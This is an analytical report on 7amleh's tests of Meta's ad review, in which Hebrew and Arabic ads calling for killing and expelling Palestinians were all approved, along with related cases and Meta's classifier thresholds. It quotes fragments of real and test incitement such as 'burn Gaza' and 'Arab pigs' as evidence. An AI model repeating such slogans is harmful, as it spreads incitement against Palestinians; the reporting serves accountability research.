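# 7amleh's 2023 test of Meta's ad review with ads inciting violence against Palestinians

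## The assassination ad and the test that followed

In November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh submitted ads to Facebook that called for killing Palestinians and driving them out. The group wanted to test whether Facebook's owner, Meta, which checks ads against its rules before they can run, would reject them. It did not intend to publish the ads. Meta approved them all. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, reported the result on 21 November 2023 in *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist*.

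7amleh got the idea for the test from a real ad that its founder came across in October. An Israeli group, Ad Kan, had paid for the ad, which called for the assassination of an American activist. It was not one of the test ads, though some news outlets later confused it with them.

### 7amleh and its line to Meta

7amleh (pronounced roughly "hamleh"; the 7 stands for an Arabic letter) is a non-profit organisation, in full 7amleh – The Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media. It researches and campaigns for Palestinian digital rights and trains activists in digital security, according to its *About Us* page. Its co-founder and executive director, Nadim Nashif, has worked on youth and community development for more than 20 years and earlier founded Baladna, an association for Arab youth, according to the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka.

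Much of 7amleh's work is collecting complaints about social media companies. Palestinians report that platforms take down posts that broke no rule and leave up posts, mostly in Hebrew, that incite violence against them. In a briefing of 1 November 2023, 7amleh counted 627 cases on Meta's platforms since 7 October, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel that started the war. Of these, 283 were cases of censorship and 344 were cases of hate speech or incitement.

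The Intercept described 7amleh in 2023 as a formal partner of Meta on censorship and free expression. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), a study that 7amleh published, identifies the organisation as a member of Meta's Trusted Partner Programme, through which selected civil society groups flag urgent problems and supply local context. These groups can flag a post only after someone has seen it.

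### How Meta approves an ad

An unpaid Facebook post normally goes up at once, but an ad must pass a review first. The advertiser creates the ad in Meta's online ad-buying tool, chooses an audience and a schedule, and places the order. The ad's status then changes to "In review". According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review may cover the ad's text, images, video and targeting, as well as the web page it links to, and is usually finished within 24 hours. If Meta finds a violation, it rejects the ad and may also restrict the advertiser's account. Otherwise, it tells the advertiser that the ad has passed and can run.

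Approval is therefore permission to run an ad, and an ad can be approved without anyone having seen it. Meta reserves the right to review any ad again at any time, including after it has gone live, and to withdraw its approval (a retroactive rejection).

Facebook's documentation describes automated screening as the "primary method" of ad review, The Intercept reported. In an overview quoted by Social Media Today, Facebook said that its staff build and train the software and sometimes check ads by hand, and that it relies more heavily on human reviewers when advertisers ask for a re-review. Advertisers have no reason to ask for one if their ad has been approved, so unless a user reports it, an ad that gets past the software may well never reach a human reviewer.

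Meta uses classifiers to find text that breaks its rules. These are machine-learning programs that score how likely a text is to break a given rule, and engineers train them on examples that people have labelled as violating or harmless. A score above a confidence threshold set by the company leads to action. As Cristiano describes Meta's moderation system, the software sends suspect content to human reviewers, or enforces the rule directly when confidence is high enough. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts.

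A classifier learns from examples, so it needs enough of them in each language it covers. Meta calls its programs against hate speech and incitement "hostile speech" classifiers. It announced one for Hebrew only after an outside audit in 2022 found that Meta had none. The Intercept could not establish whether Meta also uses these classifiers to review ads.

### The ad about Paul Larudee

In October 2023 Nashif found a paid text ad about Paul Larudee in his Facebook feed. Larudee is an American who co-founded the Free Gaza Movement, a group known for sending boats to Gaza in defiance of the Israeli blockade. In Facebook's automatic translation, which misspelt his name, the ad began "It's time to assassinate Paul Larudi" and called him a terrorist. Nashif reported the ad and Facebook took it down. Neither The Intercept nor 7amleh reports how long it had been running or how many people had seen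 it.

The advertiser, Ad Kan, is a right-wing Israeli group whose name means "No more". The Intercept, summarising the group's website, reported that former army and intelligence officers founded it to combat "anti-Israeli organizations". Ad Kan was already known in Israel for undercover work. The Times of Israel's *The shadowy right-wing group infiltrating lefty organizations* recounts how its founder, Gilad Ach, and others began attending left-wing protests in 2013 while posing as activists, and later filmed the real activists with hidden cameras. Ach said he had learned the tactic from human rights groups that film Israeli soldiers, and that the only difference was that those groups film openly. Neither Ad Kan nor Larudee immediately responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

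The ad's removal did not explain how it had reached Nashif's feed. It could only have run with Meta's approval, and it broke Meta's own advertising rules. Nashif worried that similar paid posts might contribute to violence against Palestinians. He was also thinking of Myanmar, where United Nations investigators had found that Facebook posts played a "determining role" in the genocide of the Rohingya. Another group had already run a similar ad test about Myanmar. 7amleh set out to test whether Meta's approval of the ad was a fluke.

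### The test ads

7amleh wrote its own ads, in Hebrew and Arabic, and worded them to break Meta's rules unambiguously. Content moderation is often hard because the meaning of a phrase depends on who is using it and why. A news report may quote a threat, for example, and a mourner may use a word that elsewhere praises a fighter. An ad calling for the death of a civilian population has no such ambiguity, so Meta could hardly explain an approval as a close judgement call. This design tests only whether ad review catches plain violations. 7amleh describes no harmless ads in the batch, and the test doesn't show how often ad review goes wrong overall.

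To get a verdict without spreading the incitement, 7amleh scheduled the ads for later and withdrew them after the review but before they were due to appear. Meta reviews ads before publication, so this produces a real decision on an ad that nobody is shown. *Meta Should Stop Profiting from Hate* (2023), 7amleh's own account, is confusing on this point. 7amleh first writes that it "ran a targeted campaign" of ads, then that it never intended to run them and that publication stopped before they went live. The second description is accurate and matches The Intercept's account.

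Only a few phrases from the ads are in print. The Intercept and 7amleh each published some in 2023, and Abukhater (2025), in *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*, a later 7amleh report, gives two slogans. They fall into roughly these kinds:

| Kind of content | Published wording | Rule it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to kill civilians | "holocaust for the Palestinians"; wipe out "Gazan women and children and the elderly" | Ban on advocating violence |
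| Calls to burn Gaza | "burn Gaza" | Ban on advocating violence |
| Calls to expel Palestinians | "carry out a second Nakba" | Probably the ban on attacking people for their ethnicity or national origin |
| Dehumanizing language | "Arab pigs"; children from Gaza as "future terrorists" | Ban on dehumanizing people for their race, ethnicity, religion or nationality |

The Nakba is the Arabic name for the flight and expulsion of Palestinians in 1948. The bans on advocating violence and on dehumanizing people come from Meta's Community Standards, which apply to all content on its platforms, including ads. The entry for expulsion is less certain because neither 2023 account ties those ads to a particular rule. 7amleh counts them as hate speech and incitement, and the closest fit is a ban in Meta's current advertising standards. Meta loosened parts of its hate speech policy in January 2025, so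 the current wording is only a guide to the 2023 rules.

The ads were political in the everyday sense, but Meta uses the term more narrowly. It requires advertisers to complete an authorization process before running ads about social issues, elections or politics. Neither 7amleh nor The Intercept reports that 7amleh declared its ads as belonging to that category, and without such a declaration they would not be political ads in Meta's sense.

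Meta approved every ad, within an hour according to 7amleh. That speed is consistent with automated review but does not rule out human review. 7amleh is a campaigning organisation with an interest in the outcome, but The Intercept saw the confirmation emails, and a Meta spokesperson admitted that the company had approved the ads by accident.

Once it had all the approvals, 7amleh gave its documentation to The Intercept, whose journalists asked Meta for comment. Shortly afterwards, Meta sent 7amleh notices of retroactive rejection. As with the Larudee ad, Meta acted after someone outside the company had pointed out the problem.

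### Where the accounts differ

Nobody disputes the approvals. On several of the details around them, the published accounts conflict.

The Intercept and 7amleh differ on the number of ads. The Intercept reports 19 ads "in both Hebrew and Arabic", while 7amleh reports 19 ads in Hebrew and adds that it tested "the same ads in Arabic". 7amleh's version implies 38 submissions, though neither source gives that figure. Read literally, The Intercept's version implies 19 submissions in some unknown mix of the two languages. 7amleh's version is probably right, because 7amleh submitted the ads and The Intercept later refers to their "Arabic versions", which makes little sense unless the same texts existed in both languages. The approval rate is 100% either way.

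The more important disagreement is over which ads Meta rejected. The Intercept reported that Meta had retroactively rejected the Hebrew ads while the Arabic versions remained approved. 7amleh wrote only that "the ads" had been rejected. It may have meant the Hebrew ads, which its statement treats as the main test. The statement is also dated a day after The Intercept's report, so Meta may have rejected the Arabic ads in between. The Intercept's account is more specific and is the better guide to the ads' status on 21 November.

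Abukhater writes that 7amleh ran the experiment "in coordination with the Intercept", which would make the news site a participant as well as the outlet that reported the story. The 2023 accounts don't support this. 7amleh wrote at the time that it shared its documentation after Meta had approved all the ads, and The Intercept also describes 7amleh as having created and submitted them. Abukhater cites 7amleh's 2023 statement as the source for the experiment, so the phrase looks like loose wording rather than new information.

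Accounts also seem to differ on when a second real ad was found. A Facebook profile named "Migrate Now" ran ads in Arabic urging "Arabs in Judea and Samaria", the Israeli name for the West Bank, to move to Jordan. 7amleh lists ads calling for expulsion to Jordan among the discoveries that prompted its test, but The Intercept says the "Migrate Now" ad was discovered a few days after Meta had approved the test ads. 7amleh may have seen similar ads earlier, and the timing does not affect the test's result.

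Outlets that condensed The Intercept's article introduced errors, the worst of them about Ad Kan. 7amleh wrote and submitted all the test ads, and Ad Kan placed the ad about Larudee. In the original article, the sentence saying Ad Kan had placed "the ad" follows the passage on Larudee. Two Indian outlets, Telangana Today and LatestLY, ran near-identical text that put this sentence right after Meta's explanation for approving the test ads, which made Ad Kan appear to be behind the calls to kill Palestinians. Both outlets also wrote that the offending ads "were removed from the platform", although the test ads had never appeared there.

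Other reports also confused the real ads with the test ads, though to a lesser extent. *Facebook approved ads calling for violence against Palestinian* (2023), a story from the news agency IANS in Lokmat Times, describes the approved ads as calling for the murder of Palestinian "civilians and activists". The mention of activists seems to come from the real ad about Larudee, who is American. *Meta approved ads calling for violence against Palestinians* (2023), from the Pakistani site Digital Rights Monitor, includes expulsion from the "West Bank to Jordan" among the demands in 7amleh's test ads. The test did include calls for expulsion, but 7amleh used those words about the real ads it had found on Facebook.

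## What 7amleh and Meta say the approvals show

7amleh and Meta agree that Meta should have rejected the test ads. But 7amleh sees the approvals as evidence that Meta routinely fails Palestinians, while Meta describes them as the kind of mistake any ad review system occasionally makes.

### 7amleh's case

Nashif told The Intercept that the approvals were "just the latest in a series of Meta's failures towards the Palestinian people", and accused the company of "clear bias and discrimination". His case rests largely on how easy the ads should have been to detect. Meta had announced software for detecting hateful and violent Hebrew text, and few examples of such text are plainer than these ads. If they get through, Nashif argued, Meta can't do what it claims to do with machine learning. The charge of bias is harder to support from the test alone, because 7amleh did not submit comparable ads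 about any other group.

Meta knew from the 2022 audit that it had no Hebrew classifier, and Nashif said 7amleh had "not seen the company respond to almost any of our concerns". In its statement, 7amleh complained that Meta tends to apologise for individual problems without changing the system that causes them. Rejecting the test ads after a journalist's enquiry would fit this pattern, since later ads would still go through the same review.

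7amleh also thinks ads deserve a stricter check than ordinary posts. Abukhater argues that Meta has a greater responsibility for an ad's content because it takes money to spread the ad to more people. Meta seems to agree that ads need a stricter check. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023), a complaint from the London non-profit that ran the earlier ad test about Myanmar, quotes Meta as saying it holds ads to an "even stricter" standard than ordinary posts.

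The most serious claim is Nashif's, that Meta, because of its inaction, "may hold at least partial responsibility" for some of the harm to Palestinians. The test gives this claim little support, since nobody saw the test ads and 7amleh's statement does not trace any attack to a real ad. Abukhater offers more direct evidence from WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that monitors the far right online, found settlers using WhatsApp groups to plan attacks in the West Bank. But those messages don't go through ad review, so better ad review would not have stopped them.

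### Meta's answer

Meta spokesperson Erin McPike told The Intercept that the company had approved the ads by accident. She said that despite Meta's investments, there would be "things we miss or we take down in error", because "both machines and people make mistakes". She said that this is why Meta can review an ad several times, including after it goes live.

Meta has a reasonable case for putting further checks behind its first review, since some wrong approvals are unavoidable. It has millions of ads to check, as it pointed out in a reply quoted in Arab News' *Investigation finds Meta profiting from ads promoting Israeli settlements in West Bank* (2025), and nobody makes millions of decisions without errors. A stricter filter could also easily silence more Palestinians, and 7amleh itself complains about wrongful removals as well as incitement. No user saw any of the test ads.

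The argument is a weak defence of these approvals. The trade-off matters for borderline ads, but Meta could reject ads like these while blocking almost nothing an honest advertiser would want to publish.

The Intercept also asked McPike whether the approvals reflected an underlying problem with the hostile speech classifier, but she did not answer. If she had said yes, she would have conceded much of 7amleh's case. Otherwise, Meta would have had to explain how every ad got past a working classifier, unless ad review did not use the classifier.

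McPike's response was not new. In 2022 Global Witness submitted ads containing hate speech in Amharic, the main language of Ethiopia, and Meta approved them. Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* prints the company's reply. The passage that McPike later repeated begins "Despite these investments" in the 2022 reply and "Despite our ongoing investments" in hers, and the next 37 words are identical. The 2022 reply then mentions teams "closely monitoring the situation", which does not appear in The Intercept's quotation from McPike. Meta also used the line about machines and people in its reply to a test in Kenya, according to Global Witness.

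McPike gave Meta's standard answer to this kind of story. Meta had already used the same wording about ads in Amharic, Swahili and English, so her statement is very weak evidence of what went wrong with the Hebrew and Arabic ads. It could still be true. Companies reuse wording that their lawyers have approved, and Meta's engineers may have been looking into the fault while the press office sent out its usual response.

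Meta's approvals after its 2022 reply are more damaging. A week after telling Meta about the problem, Global Witness submitted two more Amharic ads, and Meta approved both within hours. "Accident" is a poor description of the error because Meta had already admitted it and then repeated it.

### Review after an ad goes live

Meta's defence relies heavily on the checks that follow approval. 7amleh's test could not measure how well those checks work, because 7amleh withdrew the ads before they could run. Meta made a similar point about a test in Norway, saying that the ads "never went live". Global Witness replied that an ad this blatant can do harm once it is live, and that Meta ought to catch it beforehand.

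The real ad calling for Larudee's assassination gives some idea of how Meta's later checks work. It went live, and Meta removed it only after Nashif reported it.

The "Migrate Now" ads, which told West Bank Palestinians to leave for Jordan "before it's too late", are a less clear case. 7amleh called the wording "coded language" and an obvious attempt at intimidation. These ads would probably be harder for a classifier to detect than the test ads, because they contain no explicit threat and could almost be read as a relocation offer. But a Palestinian reading them in November 2023, a few weeks into the war, would have understood the threat.

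Facebook closed the "Migrate Now" page after the ads had already run. Abukhater cites a Sky News Arabia story whose headline reports the closure, dated 20 November 2023, the day before The Intercept published its article. Neither Abukhater nor The Intercept explains what prompted the closure. Meta may have found the page through its later checks, or it may again have acted on a complaint.

If the Hebrew and Arabic test ads carried the same texts, Meta recognised the violations in one language when it reviewed the ads a second time but didn't act on them in the other, at least until The Intercept published its story.

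A far larger case became public in October 2026. According to Jones (2026), a covert campaign placed anti-Muslim and anti-migrant ads in Europe, Lebanon and the United States over 37 months. Jones spent three years investigating it with Sohan Dsouza. Meta removed the first network around mid-May 2024, about seven months after the campaign began. The advertising resumed under new names that November and returned at scale in October 2025, by which time it was also on YouTube and TikTok.

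These cases are not a fair sample of Meta's later checks, though, because outsiders mostly find the ads that Meta missed. If Meta approves a violent ad, then removes it on a second look ten minutes later, the ad may draw no complaints or press coverage. Only Meta knows how often that happens, and McPike's published statement contains no figures.

### Whether 19 ads are enough

The Intercept reports no objection from Meta to the size of 7amleh's test, but Meta had objected to the size of earlier tests. In 2022 Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted ads containing election disinformation in the United States, and later ads containing death threats against election workers. Meta said the disinformation test was based on "a very small sample of ads" that did not represent the political ads it reviews every day. It said the ads containing death threats were also a small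 sample and "not representative of what people see on our platforms".

Global Witness, which had submitted over 100 ads in total, conceded that its samples were tiny compared with the number of ads Meta accepts. It argued that a small test is still informative when Meta approves most of the ads, and more so when the result recurs in several countries and languages. Outsiders can't easily run a much larger test because it would require many Facebook accounts, which Meta does not permit. Meta banned the accounts behind the tests after Global Witness identified them.

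Global Witness said it hoped such extreme speech was not typical of Meta's ads, but that Meta should be able to detect it regardless. That seems right, since ad review should catch violations even when they are rare. The language of 7amleh's test ads is also not unusual on Facebook. Abukhater reports that 7amleh's monitoring software logged the Hebrew phrase for "Erase Gaza" more than 18,000 times in Facebook comments in 2024, although those were comments and not ads.

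How much 19 approvals can show is a matter of arithmetic. Take one language only, because the Arabic ads repeated the Hebrew texts and counting both would exaggerate the evidence. Suppose that Meta approves ads like these with probability p, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance of 19 approvals in a row is then p^19. Setting this equal to 5%, a conventional cut-off for an unlikely result, gives:

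p^19 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 0.85

If Meta approved about 85% of such ads, a test like 7amleh's would still produce 19 approvals in a row about one time in twenty. If Meta stopped one such ad in four, that would happen about once in 240 tests, and if it stopped half, about once in 520,000. A bigger test would not have added much. For 100 approvals out of 100 to have the same one-in-twenty chance, Meta would have to approve about 97% of such ads, compared with 85% for the run of 19.

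The 85% applies only to ads as blatant as 7amleh's, since the group submitted nothing milder. Global Witness assumes that Meta would do even worse with subtler material, which is plausible, but neither organisation's test measured it.

The assumption that the approvals were independent of one another is also doubtful. 7amleh presumably submitted the ads from one account and within a short time, so anything peculiar to that account or period would have affected all of them. If Meta's ad review did not use the Hebrew classifier, every Hebrew ad would have passed for the same reason, and the 19 approvals would amount to a single finding.

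This weakens the 85% figure but does little to support Meta's defence. Meta's review lets through most ads of this kind if the decisions were independent, and if they had a common cause, the approvals were not 19 separate accidents. That cause might have been a temporary fault, but this is less likely because Meta approved all 40 ads when 7amleh repeated the test in May 2025.

### Whether Meta profited

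7amleh titled its statement *Meta Should Stop Profiting from Hate*, though the text is milder and calls the company's gains "inadvertent". The test can't show that Meta profited, because the test ads never ran and so earned it nothing. Evidence for the claim has to come from ads that did run. Meta presumably charged for the Larudee and "Migrate Now" ads, but neither 7amleh nor The Intercept says how much.

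In March 2025 Al Jazeera reported finding more than 100 paid Facebook ads that promoted Israeli settlements in the West Bank, which are illegal under international law. According to Arab News, Israeli property firms had placed at least 52 of them, aimed at buyers in Israel, Britain and the United States. Other ads called for the demolition of Palestinian homes, schools and playgrounds, or asked for donations to Israeli military units in Gaza.

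Meta replied that it had "robust processes and teams to review ads" and that its review system relied mainly on automation. In the published reply, Meta does not address whether the ads broke its rules or how much it had earned from them. The property ads support the claim that Meta sells space to promote something illegal, but they are not incitement, while the demolition ads come much closer to it.

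The campaigning organisation Ekō found better evidence for 7amleh's claim in December 2024. Middle East Eye's *Facebook hosted adverts fundraising for Israeli army and lawmakers* describes Hebrew ads, paid for by Israeli members of parliament, that called Palestinians "savages" and "bloodthirsty" and urged the army to use the "dahiya" doctrine, the mass destruction of civilian infrastructure. These were real ads with an audience in Israel. Meta said it did not allow hate speech and was investigating. It also said its review had "several layers of analysis and detection", a phrase it had already used about the test in Norway.

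Ekō's report also listed 98 ads raising money for Israeli army equipment, including thermal drones, rifle sights and night vision goggles. Meta took them down, but the same publishers came back. In July 2025 Ekō reported another 117 that had run between March and June. *Meta ran ads that fundraised for Israeli Defence Forces, analysis shows* (Desmarais, 2025) describes one from a US charity seeking thermal drones to "detect and eliminate deadly threats from Hamas", and another in which snipers in northern Gaza asked for shooting tripods.

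Meta told Euronews, which published Desmarais's article, that it had removed all the ads Ekō flagged. According to BOOM's *Meta Ran Ads Raising Funds For Israeli Military Gear, Watchdog Finds*, Meta said it did so because they lacked the authorization and disclaimers it requires for political ads. An advertiser could meet those requirements by completing the authorization process and adding a disclaimer, without changing the appeal for drones. Meta had told Middle East Eye a few months earlier that it also bans ads promoting the sale or use of weapons.

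Ekō says the fundraisers collected about $2.4 million, a figure Euronews had not verified when it published. Meta earned only what the fundraisers paid for the ads, which was probably very little. Abukhater says the ads were shown at least 76,000 times in Britain and the European Union. Assuming a price of $20 per thousand showings, Meta would have earned about $1,500 from those.

It is hard to believe that Meta approves such ads for such small sums. The profit argument is more convincing when it is about the cost of reviewing ads. Automated review lets Meta sell ads quickly without paying people to read each one, and the company keeps those savings even when the software approves an ad it should have stopped.

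In a later report, *Monetizing Occupation* (2026), 7amleh accuses Meta of letting far-right and settler-affiliated pages earn revenue through its monetization programmes while they publish incitement against Palestinians. 7amleh has documented dozens of these pages. Paying a publisher of incitement would be a more direct financial tie than selling it an ad, but it doesn't involve ad review.

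## Why the automated review let the ads through

The Intercept suggested that Meta approved the ads either because its Hebrew hostile speech classifier worked badly or because Meta did not use it on ads. A weak classifier would need more training examples, which are slow to collect in a language with relatively few speakers. If the classifier already works, Meta could presumably connect it to its ad review fairly quickly.

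Meta has not said which explanation is correct. After McPike left the question unanswered in 2023, the company published two more updates on its response to the 2022 audit. Meta (2024) reports extra moderation resources for Hebrew, and Meta (2025), the final update, counts 16 of the audit's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Neither update mentions ad review or how well the Hebrew classifier works. Meta lists the classifier's launch among its improvements in a reply included in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, but the launch is consistent with either explanation.

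### The Hebrew classifier

During fighting between Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to review how it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen published the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022). According to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024), the auditors found that Meta's systems had flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate than Hebrew content. This was partly because Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew.

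In its official response, quoted by The Intercept, Meta said a Hebrew classifier would "significantly improve" its handling of "major spikes in violating content", such as those during flare-ups of the conflict. By September 2023, Meta had reported that the classifier was complete, according to *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023). 7amleh welcomed the classifier that month and asked for data on how accurately it detected hate speech, before the next big spike began on 7 October.

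Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had internally admitted it "hadn't been using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments" because it had too little data for the program to work adequately, as quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). *It’s not a glitch*, by the international digital rights group Access Now, cites reports that the classifier "still wasn't operational" in October. That claim is broader than the Journal's, which covers only Instagram comments, so Meta may have been running the classifier on Facebook posts at the time.

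A shortage of Hebrew data explains mistakes about slang or sarcasm better than it explains missing a call for a "holocaust for the Palestinians". The shortage itself is plausible, because Hebrew has about 10 million speakers and Arabic about 400 million, so Meta has far fewer Hebrew posts to train on.

The Journal's report also suggests that The Intercept's two explanations could both be true. Meta had announced a classifier and then left it switched off in a place where it worked badly, and it may have done the same in ad review.

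The Guardian's August 2024 article suggests that Meta may not have known how good its Hebrew moderation was. A former employee gave the newspaper internal documents, current as of that spring, describing a quality check called "policy precision", in which human experts grade decisions by moderators and software against Meta's rules to produce an accuracy score. Meta ran this check for languages including English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai. The documents describe scoring as "unfeasible" for a portion of Hebrew decisions because of an "absence of translation", which the former employee attributed to a lack of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Checks on Hebrew were "ad hoc" instead.

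Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. Meta could have some Hebrew-speaking auditors and still lack a routine accuracy score, so its reply doesn't quite contradict the documents. The Guardian quotes no accuracy figure from Meta, though one would have been the obvious rebuttal. The documents are about moderation in general. They show that Meta was less likely to notice if the classifier performed badly, but they don't establish that it performed badly.

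In October 2024, 12 organisations including 7amleh asked Meta to publish the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) reproduces their letter. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags very little can have high precision but low recall. The 2023 test in effect measured recall for the whole of ad review, using a very small sample of blatant incitement, and the result was zero.

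Meta's final update on the audit gives none of these figures. In it, Meta also drops a proposal to track how common attacks on particular groups are, citing limited resources. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) had already criticised the company for publishing no error rates for its automated moderation.

The best outside evidence that the classifier is weak comes from ordinary posts, which don't go through ad review. Between October 2023 and May 2025, 7amleh's staff verified 2,265 cases of harmful content on Meta's platforms, many of them in Hebrew, and reported them to the company. According to Abukhater, Meta removed most of them. So Meta usually agreed that the content should go, but its software had not dealt with it before 7amleh reported it. 7amleh can't see what the software caught, so the count doesn't show what share of harmful content it missed. Abukhater also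 concedes that some of the worst Hebrew terms have become harder to find in searches.

### The Arabic ads and the 25% threshold

A weak Hebrew classifier doesn't explain why the Arabic ads passed. Meta already had an Arabic hostile speech classifier in 2021. The audit judged Meta's Arabic classifiers "likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than other dialects", but the wording of plain calls for mass killing probably doesn't vary much by dialect. It seems likelier that the training data contained too few suitable examples, because Arabic posts calling for the extermination of Palestinians must be rare.

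The Journal also reported in October 2023 that Meta had lowered how certain its software had to be before removing an Arabic post, from 80% to 25%. The Intercept therefore found it particularly surprising that Meta had approved Arabic ads calling for murder.

This summary is too broad, however. A December 2023 letter from US Senator Elizabeth Warren's office to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking about the suppression of Palestinian content, quotes the Journal directly and gives more detail. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its software was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After 7 October, it lowered the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, then to 25% for users in the occupied Palestinian territories. Shtaya says these were Instagram comments and lists Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt among the places under the 40% threshold.

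The 25% threshold therefore applied to comments and depended on the commenter's location rather than the language, so it covered an English comment from Ramallah but not an Arabic one from Morocco. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta's reason was that more comments from Palestinians broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories to get the same results as elsewhere in the region.

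In December 2023 the Oversight Board, the outside body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, said Meta had also temporarily lowered other thresholds, making it easier for its classifiers to remove hate speech and incitement. The change covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board gave no percentages, and neither it nor the accounts of the Journal's report mentioned any change for ads.

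Suppose the Arabic classifier gives a sentence a score of 60%. In late October 2023, Meta would have hidden an Instagram comment with that sentence if it came from Ramallah, where the threshold was 25%, or from Tel Aviv, where it was 40%. Meta would have left the comment up if it came from Paris, where the usual 80% threshold applied. If ad review used the same classifier and still had the 80% threshold, an ad with the same sentence would have passed wherever it came from.

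The Arabic approvals could therefore mean that Meta ran a classifier on ads but set the threshold too high. Meta has not published a threshold for ads, if there is one. For a high threshold to be the whole explanation, every Arabic ad must have scored below it. If the threshold was around 80%, that would be a poor performance on texts this violent. A much higher threshold would be an odd choice, since Meta claims to hold ads to a stricter standard than ordinary posts.

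It seems more likely that Meta did not run its hostile speech classifiers on ads, or did not act on their scores, than that the classifiers were too weak to catch the ads. Either failure would explain the approvals in both Hebrew and Arabic, whereas weak classifiers would need a separate explanation for each language.

### Identical images as ads and as posts

Submitting the same material as both an ordinary post and an ad would directly test which of the two explanations is right. If Meta removes the post but approves the ad, it has a working tool that it isn't applying to ads. 7amleh did not do this, but AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, did something similar with pornography.

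AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) reports that Meta approved and distributed more than 3,000 pornographic ads over the previous year. The ads appeared on screens over 8 million times in the European Union alone. When the investigators uploaded identical images from regular user accounts, Meta's software detected and removed them. AI Forensics concluded that Meta had the technology to detect pornography but exempted advertisers from it, and that this was not a temporary bug.

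The experiment shows that Meta does not automatically run every check on ads that it runs on ordinary posts. Before January 2025, an outsider could reasonably have assumed that it did, because the Community Standards cover both. The finding makes it more plausible that Meta also left its hostile speech classifiers out of ad review.

The finding may not apply to text. Nudity detection works on images and doesn't depend on language, and Meta could have connected its text classifiers to ad review without connecting its image tools. The Hebrew classifier may be bad enough to miss the same sentence in an ordinary post, in which case a comparison would show no gap between ad review and the moderation of posts. The comparison is more useful for Arabic, because Meta's Arabic classifier was older and trained on more data.

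AI Forensics also started from ads that had already passed, so its experiment can't measure how many pornographic ads Meta stops. The experiment changed the account as well as the route, and Meta may treat an established advertiser more leniently than an unknown user, even if it runs the same software on both.

### The repeat of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, 7amleh repeated its test to see whether Meta's ad review had improved. It submitted 40 ads in Hebrew, 20 aimed at users in the occupied West Bank and 20 at users in Israel. According to Abukhater, all of them contained direct incitement or called for the erasure of Palestinians and Gaza, and Meta approved all 40. As in 2023, 7amleh never intended to publish them.

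Abukhater quotes three of the ads in translation. One recommends that Gaza's residents cross into Egypt, "because we will burn Gaza". Another reads "Not to erase Gaza... but to burn it with all its inhabitants". The third reads "Only a second Nakba can erase the shame".

The phrase "erase Gaza" should have been especially easy to catch. Meta had known since October 2023 that it was circulating as a Hebrew hashtag, and said publicly at the time that it had blocked searches for hashtags that consistently broke its rules. According to the Guardian, Meta's software also matches new posts against banks of phrases, images and videos that the company has already judged to break its rules. Unlike a classifier, a bank doesn't need thousands of labelled examples, so the shortage of Hebrew data is a poor excuse for missing a phrase Meta already knew. Meta might not have wanted to block every text containing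 "erase Gaza", since people also quote it to condemn it, but it could at least have sent such an ad to a human reviewer.

The "second Nakba" ad is weaker evidence. In April 2025 an Israeli group associated with the army posted on Instagram about a Nakba of "1948 - 2025", presenting it as something that could come true. After the post was reported, Meta found "no violation of our policies" and left it up. If Meta reads its rules that way, it might have approved the ad even after careful human review. Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025. Neither point is a defense for approving the two ads about burning Gaza.

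The repeat test in May 2025 had the same result, even though Meta had had more time. In November 2023, Meta could have argued that its Hebrew classifier was only weeks old and that a war had just begun. By May 2025, the classifier had been in place for about 20 months, and 7amleh's first test had been public for 18. Meta had been able to collect a great deal of Hebrew incitement in the meantime, including the cases that 7amleh reported.

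The larger batch slightly raises the approval rate needed to explain the result. If the decisions were independent, Meta would have to approve about 93% of such ads for 40 approvals in a row to have a one-in-twenty chance, compared with 85% for the run of 19. The same doubts about independence apply, and Abukhater doesn't say whether the ads for Israel repeated the texts of the ads for the West Bank. If they did, 7amleh tested only 20 texts. The sourcing is also weaker than in 2023, when The Intercept saw the approval emails, because the repeat is known from 7amleh's own report.

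Dividing the ads between two audiences revealed little because Meta approved them all. At most, the result shows that targeting the West Bank, where settlers had been attacking Palestinians, did not lead Meta to stop ads inciting violence in Hebrew.

7amleh submitted no Arabic ads this time, though they would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. If Meta had rejected the Arabic versions and approved the Hebrew ones, that would have pointed to the Hebrew classifier. If it had again approved both, a problem with ad review as a whole would have seemed more likely.

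7amleh also did not publish the same texts as ordinary posts, and it had good reason not to, since that would have meant publishing incitement. It could have limited the audience to its own staff, although Meta may not check such posts in the same way. The repeat test confirms that ad review fails on blatant Hebrew incitement, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether the classifier performed badly or wasn't used.

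### Ad review in 2026

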